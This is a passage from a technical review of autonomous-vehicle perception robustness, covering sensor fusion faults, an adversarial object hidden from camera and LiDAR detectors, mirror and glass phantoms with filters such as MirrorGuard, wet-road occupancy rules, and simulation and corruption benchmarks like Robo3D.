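The scores are average precision over all object classes, in percent. The fusion detectors' scores fell by about half, much like the LiDAR-only detector's, so they apparently found few of the objects that remained visible only in the images. The camera-only detector scored higher than all three.

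Retraining MVX-Net on simulated faults raised its average score across all faults from 38.4 to 40.9. However, its score under LiDAR faults fell from 26.4 to 24.6, so the improvement came from handling camera faults better.

Fusion has improved since 2022. *MambaFusion* (2026) keeps 67% of its normal average precision without LiDAR and 85% without cameras. Its training randomly switches sensors off, so the network learns to work with the rest. *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) reports, however, that common methods still deteriorate substantially when one sensor's data are missing or corrupted. *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (2025) found that one widely used detector performs significantly worse without LiDAR.

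Add-on modules can help detectors already in use. *Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection* (Dong, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) reports gains of 1.2% with missing cameras and 4.4% in low light, but both figures concern camera problems rather than LiDAR errors.

When a LiDAR fails completely, the software can switch to cameras, but a scan that lacks only one black car looks normal everywhere else, so the fault is also harder to recognise. *SARFusion* (2026) addresses this by choosing for each object whether to rely on the camera, LiDAR or both. It notes that many existing methods focus on predefined faults or the failure of a whole sensor. A detector that performs well with LiDAR switched off may therefore still miss a dark car in an otherwise normal scan.

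### A printed object that defeated both sensors

Fusion helps against an attack only if at least one sensor still works. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested whether a single object could mislead the camera and LiDAR detectors at once. Their program, which had full knowledge of both detectors, reshaped the surface of ordinary objects, including a traffic cone, until neither detector reported them.

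The team added the objects digitally to 100 recorded driving scenes and counted a success only if both detectors missed the object, so that no rule for merging the two detectors' lists could have recovered it. Success rates ranged from 91 to 100% across objects and detector combinations.

The physical evidence is more limited because the test on a real road covered only LiDAR. Apollo's detector found a printed object in 1 of 108 frames and a plain box of the same size in 84 of 99. The box is a better control here than in the 2019 LiDAR-only study, where the detector often missed the plain box too.

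A test of camera and LiDAR together used a miniature road, a phone camera and a small printed cone. Both detectors missed the printed cone at 18 of 20 positions, while an ordinary cone was detected at 19. All 20 positions were in a small area close to the sensors, so the test provides little evidence about detection during an approach from a distance.

In a driving simulator, a car running Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and stopped for an ordinary cone in all 100. The attack still succeeded 66% of the time against the best defence the team tried.

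These results apply to detectors from 2021 or earlier and to late fusion with fixed rules. The team did not test networks that learn how to combine the sensors, or a system with radar. The newer fusion studies above deal with missing data and bad weather, so their better scores do not show whether current systems would detect such an object.

Cameras can also fail independently of LiDAR. In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) digitally altered the image of the car ahead in recorded video. When that car was within 20 m, the strongest attack shifted a camera-based model's distance estimate by 34 m on average, compared with 0.3 m for random noise.

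### Reflective clothing and automatic braking

Clothing that makes a pedestrian more visible to drivers can make some automatic braking systems perform worse. Kidd and Spivey (2025) tested this for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers, in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*. Three 2023 cars approached a crossing at 40 km/h at night while an adult-sized dummy moved across. The study lists cameras on all three cars, radar on two that it doesn't identify, and no LiDAR.

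The dummy wore white clothes, black clothes, or black clothes with either a reflective jacket or reflective strips on the limbs and joints. Such strips help human drivers recognise a person from their movements.

| Car | Trials that ended in a collision | Average speed reduction | Response to the reflective strips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | 84% of 55 | 22% | Did not slow |
| Mazda CX-5 | 88% of 59 | 41% | Did not slow |
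| Subaru Forester | 2% of 53 | 98% | Stopped in every trial but one |

The Honda never slowed for the jacket, but without street lighting the Mazda cut its speed by 53%, compared with 30% for plain black clothing. Kidd and Spivey suggest that strips on black clothes may look like separate pieces rather than a whole person. They tested only three cars, with at most three trials per condition, so the results show large differences between systems but not how common the problem is.

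Two of the three cars failed to slow for the strips, and at least one of those two had radar, since only one of the three lacked it. The radar may have received an echo from the dummy that the software didn't treat as a reason to brake. LiDAR should get a strong return from such strips, because they reflect light back towards its source, but that would prevent a crash only if the fusion software acted on it.

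IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* describes an earlier round of tests on eight small SUVs in full darkness. Their systems used one camera, two cameras, a camera with radar, or radar alone, and no type of sensor consistently outperformed the others.

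## Removing false points and handling missing ones

Software can remove most of a mirror's false points using LiDAR data alone, because each point has a direction, a distance and a brightness that help it check whether a straight path to the point is possible. It cannot restore a return that the sensor never recorded. In that case only the beam's direction is available, so the software needs a rule for how to treat all the space along the beam.

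### How MirrorGuard finds a phantom

Defences against laser spoofing do poorly against mirrors because every point in a mirror phantom is a real measurement. Bouferroum and colleagues drew tight boxes around 191 phantoms in the mirror recordings by Yahia and colleagues and applied two published tests. Neither CARLO, which rejects objects with too many points behind them, nor ADoPT, which looks for inconsistencies between successive scans, flagged any of the phantoms.

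Their own filter, MirrorGuard, works in five steps:

1. It sets the road surface aside, groups the remaining points into clusters and looks for flat, nearly vertical ones that could be mirrors. Its main test also requires such a board to be much brighter than other surfaces at a similar distance.
2. It looks for clusters that lie beyond the board in the same directions, and checks whether the straight line to each point crosses the board.
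3. It compares the brightness of each suspicious cluster with that of other surfaces at about the same distance.
4. It follows the cluster over several scans and confirms it as a phantom if the evidence persists.
5. It removes the confirmed points, along with dark neighbouring points at similar distances, before the scan reaches the detector or the occupancy grid.

The second step uses the geometry of the mirror. Suppose the sensor is at the origin, m is a point on the board and n is the unit vector perpendicular to it. The straight line to a recorded point p then crosses the board's plane at a fraction λ of the way:

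λ = (m · n) / (p · n)

If λ is between 0 and 1 and the crossing lies within the board's edges, the board is between the sensor and the point. In the earlier mirror example, the board is 10 m away and the phantom is 16 m away in the same direction, so λ is 0.625. An opaque board blocks a direct beam, so the light must have taken another path.

Real measurements blur the board's edges, and many flat surfaces in a street are not mirrors. On the recordings, the test for points beyond a board found 96.8% of the phantom points by itself, but only 58.4% of the points it removed were false. With the other steps added, 98.3% of the removed points were false.

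### Why the phantom is dark

Light that produces a phantom reflects off the mirror twice. If the mirror reflects a share ρ of the light, a share ρ of the pulse reaches the object, and the mirror then sends a share ρ of the scattered light back to the sensor. The received power is therefore

P_phantom = ρ² · P_direct

where P_direct is the power the sensor would receive from the same object over a path of the same length without the mirror's losses. For the 90% mirror in the earlier example, ρ² is 81%.

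The recorded phantoms were much darker than that, with only 0.14 to 0.17 times the brightness of their surroundings. For the mirror alone to cause this loss, it would have to reflect 37 to 41% of the light, far less than an ordinary mirror does.

The comparison with the surroundings explains much of the gap because it also depends on how dark the reflected object is. If the mirror reflects 90% of the light, the reflected car would need to appear about 17 to 21% as bright as the background. This is plausible because glossy bodywork sends much of the light away from the sensor. In one recording, even a white parked car produced a phantom only 0.135 times as bright as the background.

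The result of the darkness test therefore depends more on the reflected object than on the mirror. The test is also far too imprecise to use alone, because a threshold that caught 59% of the phantom points would also remove 5% of all other points, including those from dark asphalt and dark cars. MirrorGuard avoids most of these false removals by applying the test only to clusters beyond a suspected board.

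Bouferroum and colleagues also tested the filter on brighter phantoms. At about twice the recorded brightness, it removed 89.3% of phantom points in the recordings, down from 96.3%, and 81.6% in simulation, down from 98.7%. The simulated car still did not stop for the phantom in any of ten drives.

### Results on recordings and in simulated drives

The main test of MirrorGuard used 224 hand-labelled scans from nine drives past a mirror. The filter removed 96.31% of the 21,837 points on the phantom car, with a precision of 98.30%. It wrongly removed 483 of 22.9 million other points. It began removing phantom points in either the first labelled scan that contained the phantom or the next one.

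The closed-loop test ran Autoware in a driving simulator extended with mirror reflections. In a closed loop, the car's reaction affects what the sensor records next, so the test covers every step from scanning to braking.

| Measure | Without MirrorGuard | With MirrorGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Grid cells that the phantom occupied, per recorded scan | 9.8 | 2.0 |
| Recorded scans in which the detector CenterPoint reported the phantom as a car | 13 of 216 | 0 of 216 |
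| Recorded scans with a phantom obstacle in the car's path, largest mirror | 41 of 85 | 1 of 85 |
| Simulated drives in which the car stopped for the phantom | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Simulated drives in which a following car hit it | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

After filtering, CenterPoint still detected 3,275 of the 3,296 real objects it had detected in the unfiltered recordings, a loss of 0.6%.

The results are strong for this attack but cover a narrow range of conditions. All nine recordings come from one site and one sensor, and show the test car's own reflection. The simulated drives at each mirror angle differed only in the software's start-up timing, so 20 drives should not be counted as independent trials. The team also set the limits of one of the filter's alarms to suit this attack. Without that alarm and a second one, the filter removed 94.1% of the phantom points.

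For comparison, Bouferroum and colleagues trained five learned filters on the same recordings, always keeping one recording back for testing. The best, LMNet, performed about as well as MirrorGuard, finding 98.4% of the phantom points at 97.2% precision. When the training data contained no recordings at the tested mirror angle, LMNet found only 50.0% of the phantom points at the two outer angles, while MirrorGuard found 96.6%. When trained only on simulated scans, all five learned filters removed far more genuine points than false ones from the real recordings.

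MirrorGuard took an average of 59 milliseconds per scan on a server processor, and it finished 98.9% of scans within the 100 milliseconds before the next scan. Two of the learned filters were faster, at 19 and 23 milliseconds, but they ran on a graphics processor, which MirrorGuard does not need.

The filter adds delay beyond its processing time because it holds back suspicious points until it has seen enough scans. In the simulated attacks, these points reached Autoware 0.73 seconds after the scan, compared with 0.13 seconds for the rest. The filter held back only about 5% of the points in a recorded scan, including all those in the direction of a suspected board. If a pedestrian stepped in front of the board, some of the pedestrian's points would arrive 0.6 seconds late. A car at 20 km/h would travel 3.3 m in that time, in addition to its normal stopping distance of 5.4 m. In 25 simulated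 drives without a mirror, the filter neither removed nor delayed any points.

### Mirrors and puddles outside its scope

Bouferroum and colleagues limit MirrorGuard to phantoms from a single fixed, flat mirror and exclude hidden objects and the effects of weather and lighting. The filter also works only if the phantom stays in view for several scans. It missed the phantom in two of ten simulated drives at 35 km/h past mirrors at 45 and 60 degrees because the phantom disappeared too soon.

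The filter does not handle puddles because it only treats nearly vertical surfaces as possible mirrors. The software also sets the road surface aside before it looks for boards, and it concentrates on structures above the road, whereas a puddle's false points appear below the road.

Glass causes a different problem because the filter assumes that nothing behind a board can return light directly, but a person behind a window can. If the software mistook the window for a mirror, a dark coat behind it could meet every condition for removal. On two public recordings of city driving, which included a row of shop windows, the filter removed nothing from the car's path, but nobody has yet tested it systematically on glass façades or wet roads.

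### Full-waveform sensing

An ordinary LiDAR reduces the returning light to one or a few peaks and discards the rest. A full-waveform LiDAR records how the brightness changes the whole time it waits for the pulse to return. This can help with glass, because one beam may produce a faint early peak from the pane, another peak from an object behind it and a third from a reflected object. The peaks' order, height and width can help identify the false one.

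*Ghost-FWL* applies this idea to a sensor with 512 × 400 beam directions. For each direction, it records up to 700 brightness values about one nanosecond apart. In one nanosecond, light can reach an object 15 cm away and return, so 700 values cover a range of 105 m. A full frame contains about 143 million values, compared with at most 205,000 points if the sensor reported one return per direction.

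The dataset contains 24,412 labelled frames from four indoor and six outdoor scenes, with 7.5 billion labelled peaks. To label them, the team mapped each scene with a second LiDAR, removed false points from the map by hand and marked the glass. Outside the marked glass, they labelled a peak as a real object if it was within half a metre of a mapped surface, and as a phantom if it was farther away and in the area where reflections could appear. This rule mislabels phantoms that lie close to a real surface. The labelled frames come from only about 500 fixed viewpoints, with around 50 frames at each, so the dataset has much less variety than its size suggests.

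The filter is a neural network trained in two stages. The first stage uses 8,933 unlabelled frames from a moving platform. The software hides 70% of each input, and the network learns to reconstruct the missing waveforms and estimate the position, height and width of their peaks. In the second stage, the network learns from the labelled frames to classify each peak as an object, glass, a phantom or noise.

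On 1,427 frames from three new scenes, the network found 75.1% of the phantom peaks, compared with 70.4% without the first stage. The first stage helped more when labels were scarce, raising the share found from 40.3% to 60.3% with about half the training data.

After conversion to a point cloud, the reported removal rate was 91.8%. This figure may be too high, because a false point counts as removed if no point remains within one millimetre of its original position, even if it has only shifted by a centimetre. Neither measure includes the real points that the filter wrongly deletes.

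The team also ran a pedestrian detector on 102 frames with glass. When the sensor reported the three strongest peaks, the detector mistook 67.9% of the phantoms for pedestrians. Waveform filtering reduced this to 1.34%. These rates do not measure how many real pedestrians the detector still found.

Filtering also improved localisation. On a 23 m course, the average position error was 0.72 m with the two strongest peaks and 0.25 m with the waveform filter. In a separate comparison with different processing, a filter that deletes isolated points cut the two-peak error from 1.25 m to 0.50 m, so simpler methods can achieve part of the gain.

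Hardware is the main obstacle to using this in a car. Commercial sensors usually output only finished points, so the team built a custom connection to the programmable chip inside the LiDAR. The network then processed 2.35 full frames per second on a workstation, a rate at which a car at 50 km/h travels almost 6 m between frames.

The scenes also cover only part of what a road vehicle would encounter. The beam hit the glass within 40 degrees of the perpendicular, but the beam from a car driving alongside a glass façade hits it at much shallower angles, where reflections are stronger. *Ghost-FWL* shows some successful examples with water and metal but reports no success rates for them.

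### Two returns and matching reflections

Glass is simpler to find with sensors that report two returns per pulse. *Mapping with Reflection* (Zhao, Yang and Schwertfeger, 2020) compares the strongest return with the last one. If the two differ, the beam probably passed through glass, and the nearer return may come from the pane, though a beam that clips the edge of an object can also produce two different returns. The software fits a plane to the nearer points, finds the pane's frame and separates real objects behind the glass from reflected ones.

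It then moves the reflected points back across the plane to the real objects' positions. The mirror-image formula from the section on mirrors works in both directions, so a false point can provide information about an object that the sensor cannot detect directly.

When a robot mapped one floor of a building, the method reduced the share of uncorrected reflections in the map from 2.68% to 0.16%. It took 29 milliseconds per scan on one core of a laptop processor. However, the sensor keeps only two returns, the strongest and the last. If a pane, a reflected object and an object behind the glass all return light, the pane's return may be neither, in which case the sensor drops it.

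In *LiDAR Reflection Recovery via Shadow Boxing*, Kim and Paek used two returns to find mirrors. Second returns made up only 0.4% of all points, but they formed a dense patch at the mirror's centre. The software fits a plane to this patch, treats the points in a box behind it as reflections and moves them back across the plane. It also adds a vertical correction for tilted mirrors. The mirror-image formula already accounts for tilt, so this correction may compensate for errors in the fitted plane. In a laboratory room with a stationary sensor, the method processed 8.8 scans per second with a graphics processor and 2.7 without.

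Another approach is to look for the real object that matches each reflection. *GRAR* (Shao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) does this for stationary survey scanners. A general image model outlines the glass using a panoramic photograph and maps of the brightness and number of LiDAR returns. The software then fits planes to the glass and fills gaps with points calculated from where the beams would have crossed those planes. These added points are inferred from the photograph and the planes rather than measured.

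For each point behind the glass, the software calculates its mirror image in front of the glass and looks for a real surface there with a similar shape. It removes the point if the position and shape match well enough. Over six scenes, the average F1 score, which combines the share of false points found with the share of removed points that were false, was 0.891, compared with 0.876 for the best earlier method. Most of the gain came from one building, and the new method did worse in two scenes. Shao and colleagues leave vehicles to future work.

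Matching a reflection to the real object is harder from a car. *Ghost-FWL* points out that many automotive sensors cover only 80 to 120 degrees, so the real object is often out of view when its reflection appears. MirrorGuard can work without the real object in view because it needs only the board and the phantom.

In *ReAL*, Solanki, Beirne and colleagues (2025) trained a support vector machine, a standard method for sorting data into classes, to recognise interference from reflective surfaces. According to Bouferroum and colleagues, the laboratory test used a single-line LiDAR at short range, and the method does not identify which returns are false. It could therefore warn a vehicle about a reflection but could not remove the false points.

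| Data the method needs | What the software can do | Where the researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| One return per pulse, with its brightness | Remove phantoms behind a flat board | One driving site and simulation |
| Strongest and last returns | Find glass or mirrors and move reflected points back | Inside buildings |
| Complete waveform | Classify and remove phantom peaks | Ten scenes around glass |
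| Stationary survey scan and photograph | Remove reflections and estimate missing glass | Buildings and streets |

### Why a missing return stays missing

None of these filters can recover the distance to a surface from a pulse that produced no detectable signal, because an absorbed pulse leaves the same record as one that went into the sky. Software can infer a surface, as in Shao and colleagues' work on glass, but only from evidence provided by other beams, another sensor or a map.

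Adding up repeated scans can reveal a return that is too weak to register in a single scan. *Ghost-FWL* summed about 50 frames from each fixed viewpoint to make its labels. This increases the signal 50-fold but random noise only about sevenfold, so a return can be seven times weaker and still be detected. By the square-root rule, the example sensor could then detect a surface of 0.5% reflectivity at 59 m instead of 22 m. But 50 scans take five seconds, and a car at 50 km/h travels 69 m in that time. Summing also doesn't help when a mirror sends the whole pulse into the sky, because no light returns to the sensor.

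LiDAR can use indirect light to detect a mirror that returns no light directly. *Detection and Mapping of Specular Surfaces Using Multibounce Lidar Returns* describes a method that aims the laser at an ordinary wall nearby. Some light returns straight from the wall, and some travels from the wall to the mirror and then to the receiver. The receiver detects two bright spots in different directions, and the one in the mirror appears slightly later.

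Suppose the wall is at distance r, the angle between the spots is δ and the later light travels an extra distance u. If the mirror is at distance x, the leg from wall to mirror is r + u − x. The law of cosines gives

(r + u − x)² = r² + x² − 2rx cos δ

which solves to

x = u(u + 2r) / (2[u + r(1 − cos δ)])

For a wall 8 m away, a second spot 37 degrees to the side and a delay of 27 nanoseconds, u is 8 m and the mirror is 10 m away.

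In a laboratory, this method located a mirror about 2 m away with a typical error of less than 1 cm. It requires a receiver that can detect light from directions other than the one the laser points in, which an ordinary scanning LiDAR does not do. The scan took more than five and a half hours with a single-pixel receiver. The team calculates that an array of 200 × 200 pixels could collect the same data in half a second, but a car at 50 km/h travels 7 m in that time.

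### Unknown space and wet roads

If an occupancy grid leaves the cells along a beam unknown when the beam has no return, it can treat a beam in much the same way after a filter removes its false point. The cells up to the mirror are free, the mirror's cell is occupied and everything beyond it is unknown.

Removing false road points could also help with hidden objects. In the traffic-cone test, false road points behind the mirror led Autoware to mark the cone's position as free. Without them, the position would have stayed unknown. MirrorGuard does not remove these points because it sets road points aside before it searches for phantoms.

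Marking cells unknown forces the car to drive more slowly on a wet road, where many pulses return nothing although the road is clear. With a smooth film of water on the road, the example sensor detects the surface only out to about 14 m. If the car drives only into cells marked free, it must be able to stop within that distance, which limits it to 37 km/h. On a dry road, where the sensor detects the surface out to about 26 m, the limit is 54 km/h.

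Designers can allow higher speeds by assuming that every obstacle reflects at least a certain share of the light. When a return is missing, the vehicle can then mark grid cells as free up to the distance at which the sensor would have detected an obstacle with that minimum reflectivity.

| Rule for a beam without a return | Clear distance on a wet road | Highest speed from which the car can stop | Obstacles the rule can overlook |
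|---|---|---|---|
| Mark no cells free | 14 m | 37 km/h | None because of a missing return |
| Assume obstacles reflect at least 1% | 32 m | 60 km/h | Mirrors and darker surfaces |
| Assume obstacles reflect at least 5% | 71 m | 95 km/h | Mirrors and more dark surfaces |

These figures were calculated from the range equation, not measured in road tests. The two longer distances apply to upright matt obstacles that fill the beam, and falling rain would shorten both distances.

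A missing return is also weaker evidence of danger on a wet road. Suppose 2% of obstacles return nothing. If 1% of beams aimed at a clear dry road return nothing, a missing return doubles the odds of an obstacle. If 90% of beams aimed at a clear wet road return nothing, a missing return divides the odds by 45, because most obstacles would have sent the pulse back. A vehicle that braked for every gap on a wet road would almost always be braking for water, but one that ignored every gap would miss the few gaps caused by a black or mirrored object.

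## Simulating materials for perception tests

A simulator lets a team test far more combinations of material, angle and speed than it could safely try on a road, but it can reveal an optical failure only if it models the optics behind that failure. In simple ray casting, the software follows a straight line from the sensor and records a point on the first surface it meets. This works for matt walls and dry asphalt, but it also produces a solid cluster of points at the right distance for a black box, a clear pane or a mirror. The simulated car therefore stops for all three and passes a test that a real car could fail.

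Bouferroum and colleagues point out that ray casting in CARLA, the driving simulator used in both mirror studies, assumes diffuse reflection and produces no mirror returns. Both teams therefore had to add the mirror's effect themselves.

### What a material model needs

A more realistic simulator follows a pulse along every path on which enough light could come back. Suppose the light meets some mirrors or panes on its way to a matt surface of reflectivity ρ and returns the same way. If L is the length of the path one way and each mirror or pane passes on a share s of the light, the range equation becomes

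P = Pₜ · ρ · cos θ · A / (πL²) · s₁² · s₂² · …

The shares are squared because the light hits each mirror or pane twice. If P is above the sensor's threshold, the simulator records a point at distance L in the direction of the original pulse.

For example, the sensor with a range of 100 m at 10% reflectivity might scan a pane tilted 75 degrees from the perpendicular, which passes 62% of the light and reflects 38%. The light that passes through reaches a wall after travelling 20 m from the sensor, and the reflected light reaches a parked car after 25 m. If both surfaces face the beam and reflect 10%, the wall's return is 9.6 times the detection threshold and the car's is 2.3 times. The sensor records the wall if it reports the strongest return, but a false point 5 m behind the wall if it reports the last. Simple ray casting instead places a point on the pane.

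| Property to model | Error if the simulator leaves it out |
|---|---|
| Reflectivity at the laser's wavelength | Two black paints look alike although one returns ten times as much light |
| Change in reflectivity with angle | A glossy black car returns the same amount of light from every side |
| Transmission | A clear pane appears as a solid wall |
| Several bounces | Mirrors and puddles never produce phantoms or false road |
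| Detection threshold | Dark objects stay visible at any distance |
| Occlusion | Points appear behind solid objects |

A simulator cannot get a material's infrared reflectivity from the colour images it uses for its cameras, so someone has to measure it. Even with perfect measurements, the simulator also needs a model of the particular sensor, because the absorbing cloth that Kobayashi and colleagues tested disappeared from the scans of one LiDAR but not from those of others.

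### Deleted points, added points and a virtual sensor

The simplest way to represent a material is to delete its points. Kobayashi and colleagues did this when they simulated their Shadow Hack attack, in which a sheet on the road returned no points. Deletion suits a flat sheet because there is nothing behind it. To add an upright black object to a recorded scan, a tester must also delete the points that the object would hide.

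Yahia and colleagues instead added points. For each simulated scan, their software calculates the mirror's distance, angle and area. It uses a fitted formula to convert these into the probability that a phantom is visible, then makes a random draw to determine whether to add one. If it adds a phantom, it calculates the centre and number of points with further formulas and scatters the points around the centre in a small cloud with a bell-shaped distribution.

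This is enough to test how a car reacts to a sudden obstacle, but the added points do not lie along the sensor's beams and lack realistic brightness. The software also removes nothing from the scan, so it could not reproduce the team's traffic-cone trial, in which the mirror hid a real object.

Bouferroum and colleagues used a virtual sensor, a method that Nagata and colleagues had earlier applied to recorded scans. A flat mirror shows the real sensor the same scene that a second sensor, placed at the real one's mirror image, would record through a window of the mirror's size. The simulator uses this in four steps:

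1. It places a virtual LiDAR at the mirror image of the real one and scans the scene from there.
2. It keeps only the points whose beams pass through the mirror's outline.
3. It moves each of these points onto the matching beam of the real sensor, at the distance the virtual sensor measured.
4. It removes any phantom point that has a real object in front of it, and any real point that the mirror hides.

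In the worked example from the section on mirrors, the real sensor is at (0, 0), the 45-degree mirror passes through (10, 0) and the object is at (10, 6). The virtual sensor is at (10, −10), 16 m from the object, and the line between them crosses the mirror at (10, 0). The simulator therefore places a point 16 m straight ahead of the real sensor, at (16, 0), the same position the mirror-image formula gave.

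| Effect | Deleted points | Added cluster | Virtual sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hides real objects | Yes | No | Yes |
| Creates phantoms | No | Yes | Yes |
| Shows false road behind an upright mirror | No | No | Yes |
| Places phantom points along the sensor's beams | – | No | Yes |

Each virtual sensor handles one reflection from one flat surface. The method should also work for a still puddle. The virtual sensor would be as far below the water's surface as the real one is above it, and the Fresnel equations would scale the brightness. A curved car door has no single mirror image, so it would need full ray tracing with several bounces.

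Brightness is the weaker part of the virtual-sensor model. CARLA has no calibrated reflectivity values, so Bouferroum and colleagues multiplied the reflected object's reflectivity by 0.14, the lower end of the ratio they had measured between real phantoms and their surroundings. But much of that darkness came from the reflected car. If the simulated mirror reflected a bright wall instead, the phantom would be almost six times too dark, because the factor for a 90% mirror is 0.81. A filter that identifies phantoms by their darkness would then seem better than it is.

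### Checks against real scans

In Shadow Hack, the real mirror sheet removed nearly all the points, so perfect deletion is a close approximation. But only two of the simulation's five predictions of near-certain false cars held in the physical test. Because a simulator can get the number of missing points nearly right and still mispredict the detector's output, it is worth comparing that output on real and simulated scans as well as the scans themselves.

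Yahia and colleagues checked their formulas against the same nine recordings they had used to fit them. The fit (R²) was about 0.85 for the number of points, 0.98 for the sideways offset and 0.92 for the distance. These figures don't show how well the formulas would work for a new mirror position. Fitting the formulas to eight recordings and predicting the ninth would have been a fairer check.

The published simulation results do not match the printed formulas either. The study lists three mirror settings that led to a simulated crash:

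| Mirror setting | Points listed in the study | Points from the printed formula |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m, 30°, two tiles | About 200 | 142 |
| 5 m, 45°, four tiles | About 55 | 85 |
| 7 m, 60°, six tiles | About 25 | 3 |

In the two-tile setting, the paper's values give only about a 0.05% chance per scan that a phantom appears at 4 m, because the fitted range of distances ends at 3.5 m. The simulator may have used different values. Either way, the crashes show what happens if a phantom of the listed size appears, but not how often a real mirror would produce one.

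Bouferroum and colleagues made two checks. First, they checked the software's arithmetic and found that the virtual sensor was within 0.023 mm of the exact mirror image at all three angles. This rules out a programming error in the geometry but does not test the simulation against real mirrors.

The second check added a simulated mirror to a scan of an indoor scene and compared the result with a real scan of the same scene with a mirror in place. The real points around the phantom were a median of 6 cm from the nearest simulated point, which is a good match for an object the size of a car. However, the median measures only the distance from real points to simulated ones, so it would not have increased if the simulator had produced extra points that the real sensor never recorded. The check also covers only one room and a 64-beam sensor, while the road recordings came from a 128-beam sensor.

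A harder test of a simulator is whether software trained on its data works on real data. All five learned filters in the same study detected at least 96.6% of the phantom points in simulated drives they had not trained on. But LMNet, which did as well as MirrorGuard when trained on real recordings, detected only 3.1% of the phantom points in real recordings after training on simulated drives. The simulated scans must differ from real ones in ways that affect the network's performance, perhaps in the brightness of ordinary surfaces. MirrorGuard, which needs no training, performed almost as well on the real recordings as in simulation.

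The virtual sensor is therefore better suited to testing a filter than to training one. It also allows controls that are difficult on a road. The team repeated each simulated drive with the reflection switched off, so any point the filter removed was a mistake. In the closed-loop drives, they left the board in place but switched off its reflection, and the car did not stop in any of 20 runs. This shows that the reflection caused the stops, rather than the board itself. The physical trials had not separated the two.

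The simulated car left the road when it took the turn at 20 km/h, so the team ran the tests at 20 to 35 km/h on a straight route, where the phantom was off to the side. These tests show how the filter handles a brief phantom at higher speed, but not how hard a car would brake for one in a fast turn.

### Altering recorded scans

A tester can also alter a real recording, which preserves the sensor's noise and beam pattern. *Robo3D* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) applied eight kinds of damage, each at three levels of severity, to four public datasets and tested 34 detection and segmentation models. Most of the eight represent weather or sensor faults, but two represent materials.

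The wet-ground test uses the model by Hahner and colleagues with water 0.2, 1.0 or 1.2 mm deep. This model only dims or deletes road points. The test for dark vehicles, called "incomplete echo", randomly deletes 75, 85 or 95% of the points on vehicles, bicycles and motorcycles. The labels stay in place, so the detector still has to find every object.

The table gives the average precision of five detectors on the altered KITTI recordings, in percent and averaged over the three levels.

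| Detector | Original scans | Wet ground | Dark vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 66.7 | 66.7 | 54.8 |
| SECOND | 68.5 | 68.5 | 59.3 |
| PointRCNN | 70.3 | 71.8 | 62.0 |
| PV-RCNN | 72.4 | 72.9 | 63.0 |
| CenterPoint | 68.7 | 68.7 | 58.9 |

Wet ground had almost no effect, and PointRCNN even improved. That detector works on a sample of the points, so with fewer road points in the scan, more of the sample may have come from objects.

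Missing road points can still mislead a detector. Kobayashi and colleagues fooled detectors including PointPillars with a mirror sheet on a real road. Their result probably differs from that of the wet-ground test because the gaps have different shapes. The wet-ground test thins the road points over the whole scene, mostly at a distance, whereas the sheet leaves a sharp-edged hole surrounded by normal road. A puddle on an otherwise dry road resembles the sheet more closely, and *Robo3D* has no test for it.

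The benchmark's main score, the corruption error, can also mislead. It divides a detector's error on the altered scans by a reference detector's error on the same scans. PointPillars scores 106 for wet ground, meaning that its error was 6% higher than that of the reference detector, CenterPoint. But wet ground did not lower PointPillars' precision, which was already worse than CenterPoint's on the original scans. The share of its original precision that a detector keeps is a better measure of the damage.

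By that measure, detectors in the dark-vehicle test kept 82 to 88% of their precision on KITTI but only 70 to 71% of their score on the sparser nuScenes recordings. However, random deletion imitates dark paint poorly. The table shows why, using the car from the BBValidator example, 1.6 m wide and 1.5 m high, scanned from behind with the same beam spacing. The last column applies the range equation to matt paint of 1% reflectivity, which the example sensor first detects at 32 m.

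| Distance | Points on an ordinary car | After random deletion of 85% | Car with 1% matt paint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 980 | 150 | 980 |
| 20 m | 250 | 37 | 250 |
| 40 m | 60 | 9 | 0 |

Random deletion removes too many points nearby and too few far away. A detector that can recognise a car from nine scattered points would do well in the *Robo3D* test at 40 m, but the real dark car would return no points at that distance. With glossy paint, whole panels would disappear depending on their angle. A more realistic test would calculate each point's return from the paint's reflectivity, the distance and the angle, and delete the point if the return was below the threshold.

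The dark-vehicle test reproduces occlusion correctly without extra work. The original car blocked the laser when the scan was recorded, so the gap behind it is already in the data.

Wet ground affects segmentation, in which software assigns a class to every point, more than it affects detection. On the SemanticKITTI dataset, the 22 models kept 84 to 94% of their original scores. Kong and colleagues write that segmentation models are steadier than detectors on wet ground, but in their own results on the KITTI recordings, the detectors were steadier and lost almost nothing.

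They also tried to make models less sensitive to missing points. During training, one copy of a segmentation network receives the full scan, another receives a scan with 40% of its points randomly deleted, and the training pushes their predictions to match. Combined with small random changes to the size of the grid cells, this raised the share of its original score that the model kept, averaged over all eight kinds of damage, from 81.9% to 85.6%. Its score on undamaged scans barely changed. Such training should help with objects that have lost some of their points, but not with an object that has none left.

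*Robo3D* corrupts the data in only one way at a time and tests only LiDAR models, so it cannot show what happens when a black car stands on a wet road, or whether a camera would make up for the loss. It also has no test for glass or mirrors. Its interference test moves a few points to random places, which does not create a coherent phantom object.

### A fault-injection toolkit

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to cameras and radar with a toolkit of 94 routines that alter recorded data, 27 of them for LiDAR. The user chooses a fault, its severity on a four-level scale and the stretches of consecutive frames in which it occurs. The software labels every frame with the type of fault, its severity and the affected part of the sensor.

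Trackers can ignore a brief error, so when testing them it is useful to control which consecutive frames contain a fault. For a roadside object, however, the right frames depend on the vehicle's position. To simulate a mirror, for example, a tester would have to work out when the sensor passes through the positions from which the mirror produces a phantom, and add the fault to those frames.

The toolkit is based on a list of faults that, for LiDAR, includes wet ground and dark, absorbing materials. The list gives absorption by water as the cause of missing road points, but at 905 nm a thin film of water weakens the return mainly by reflecting light away. Simulating only absorption would leave out the false points that reflected light can produce below the road.

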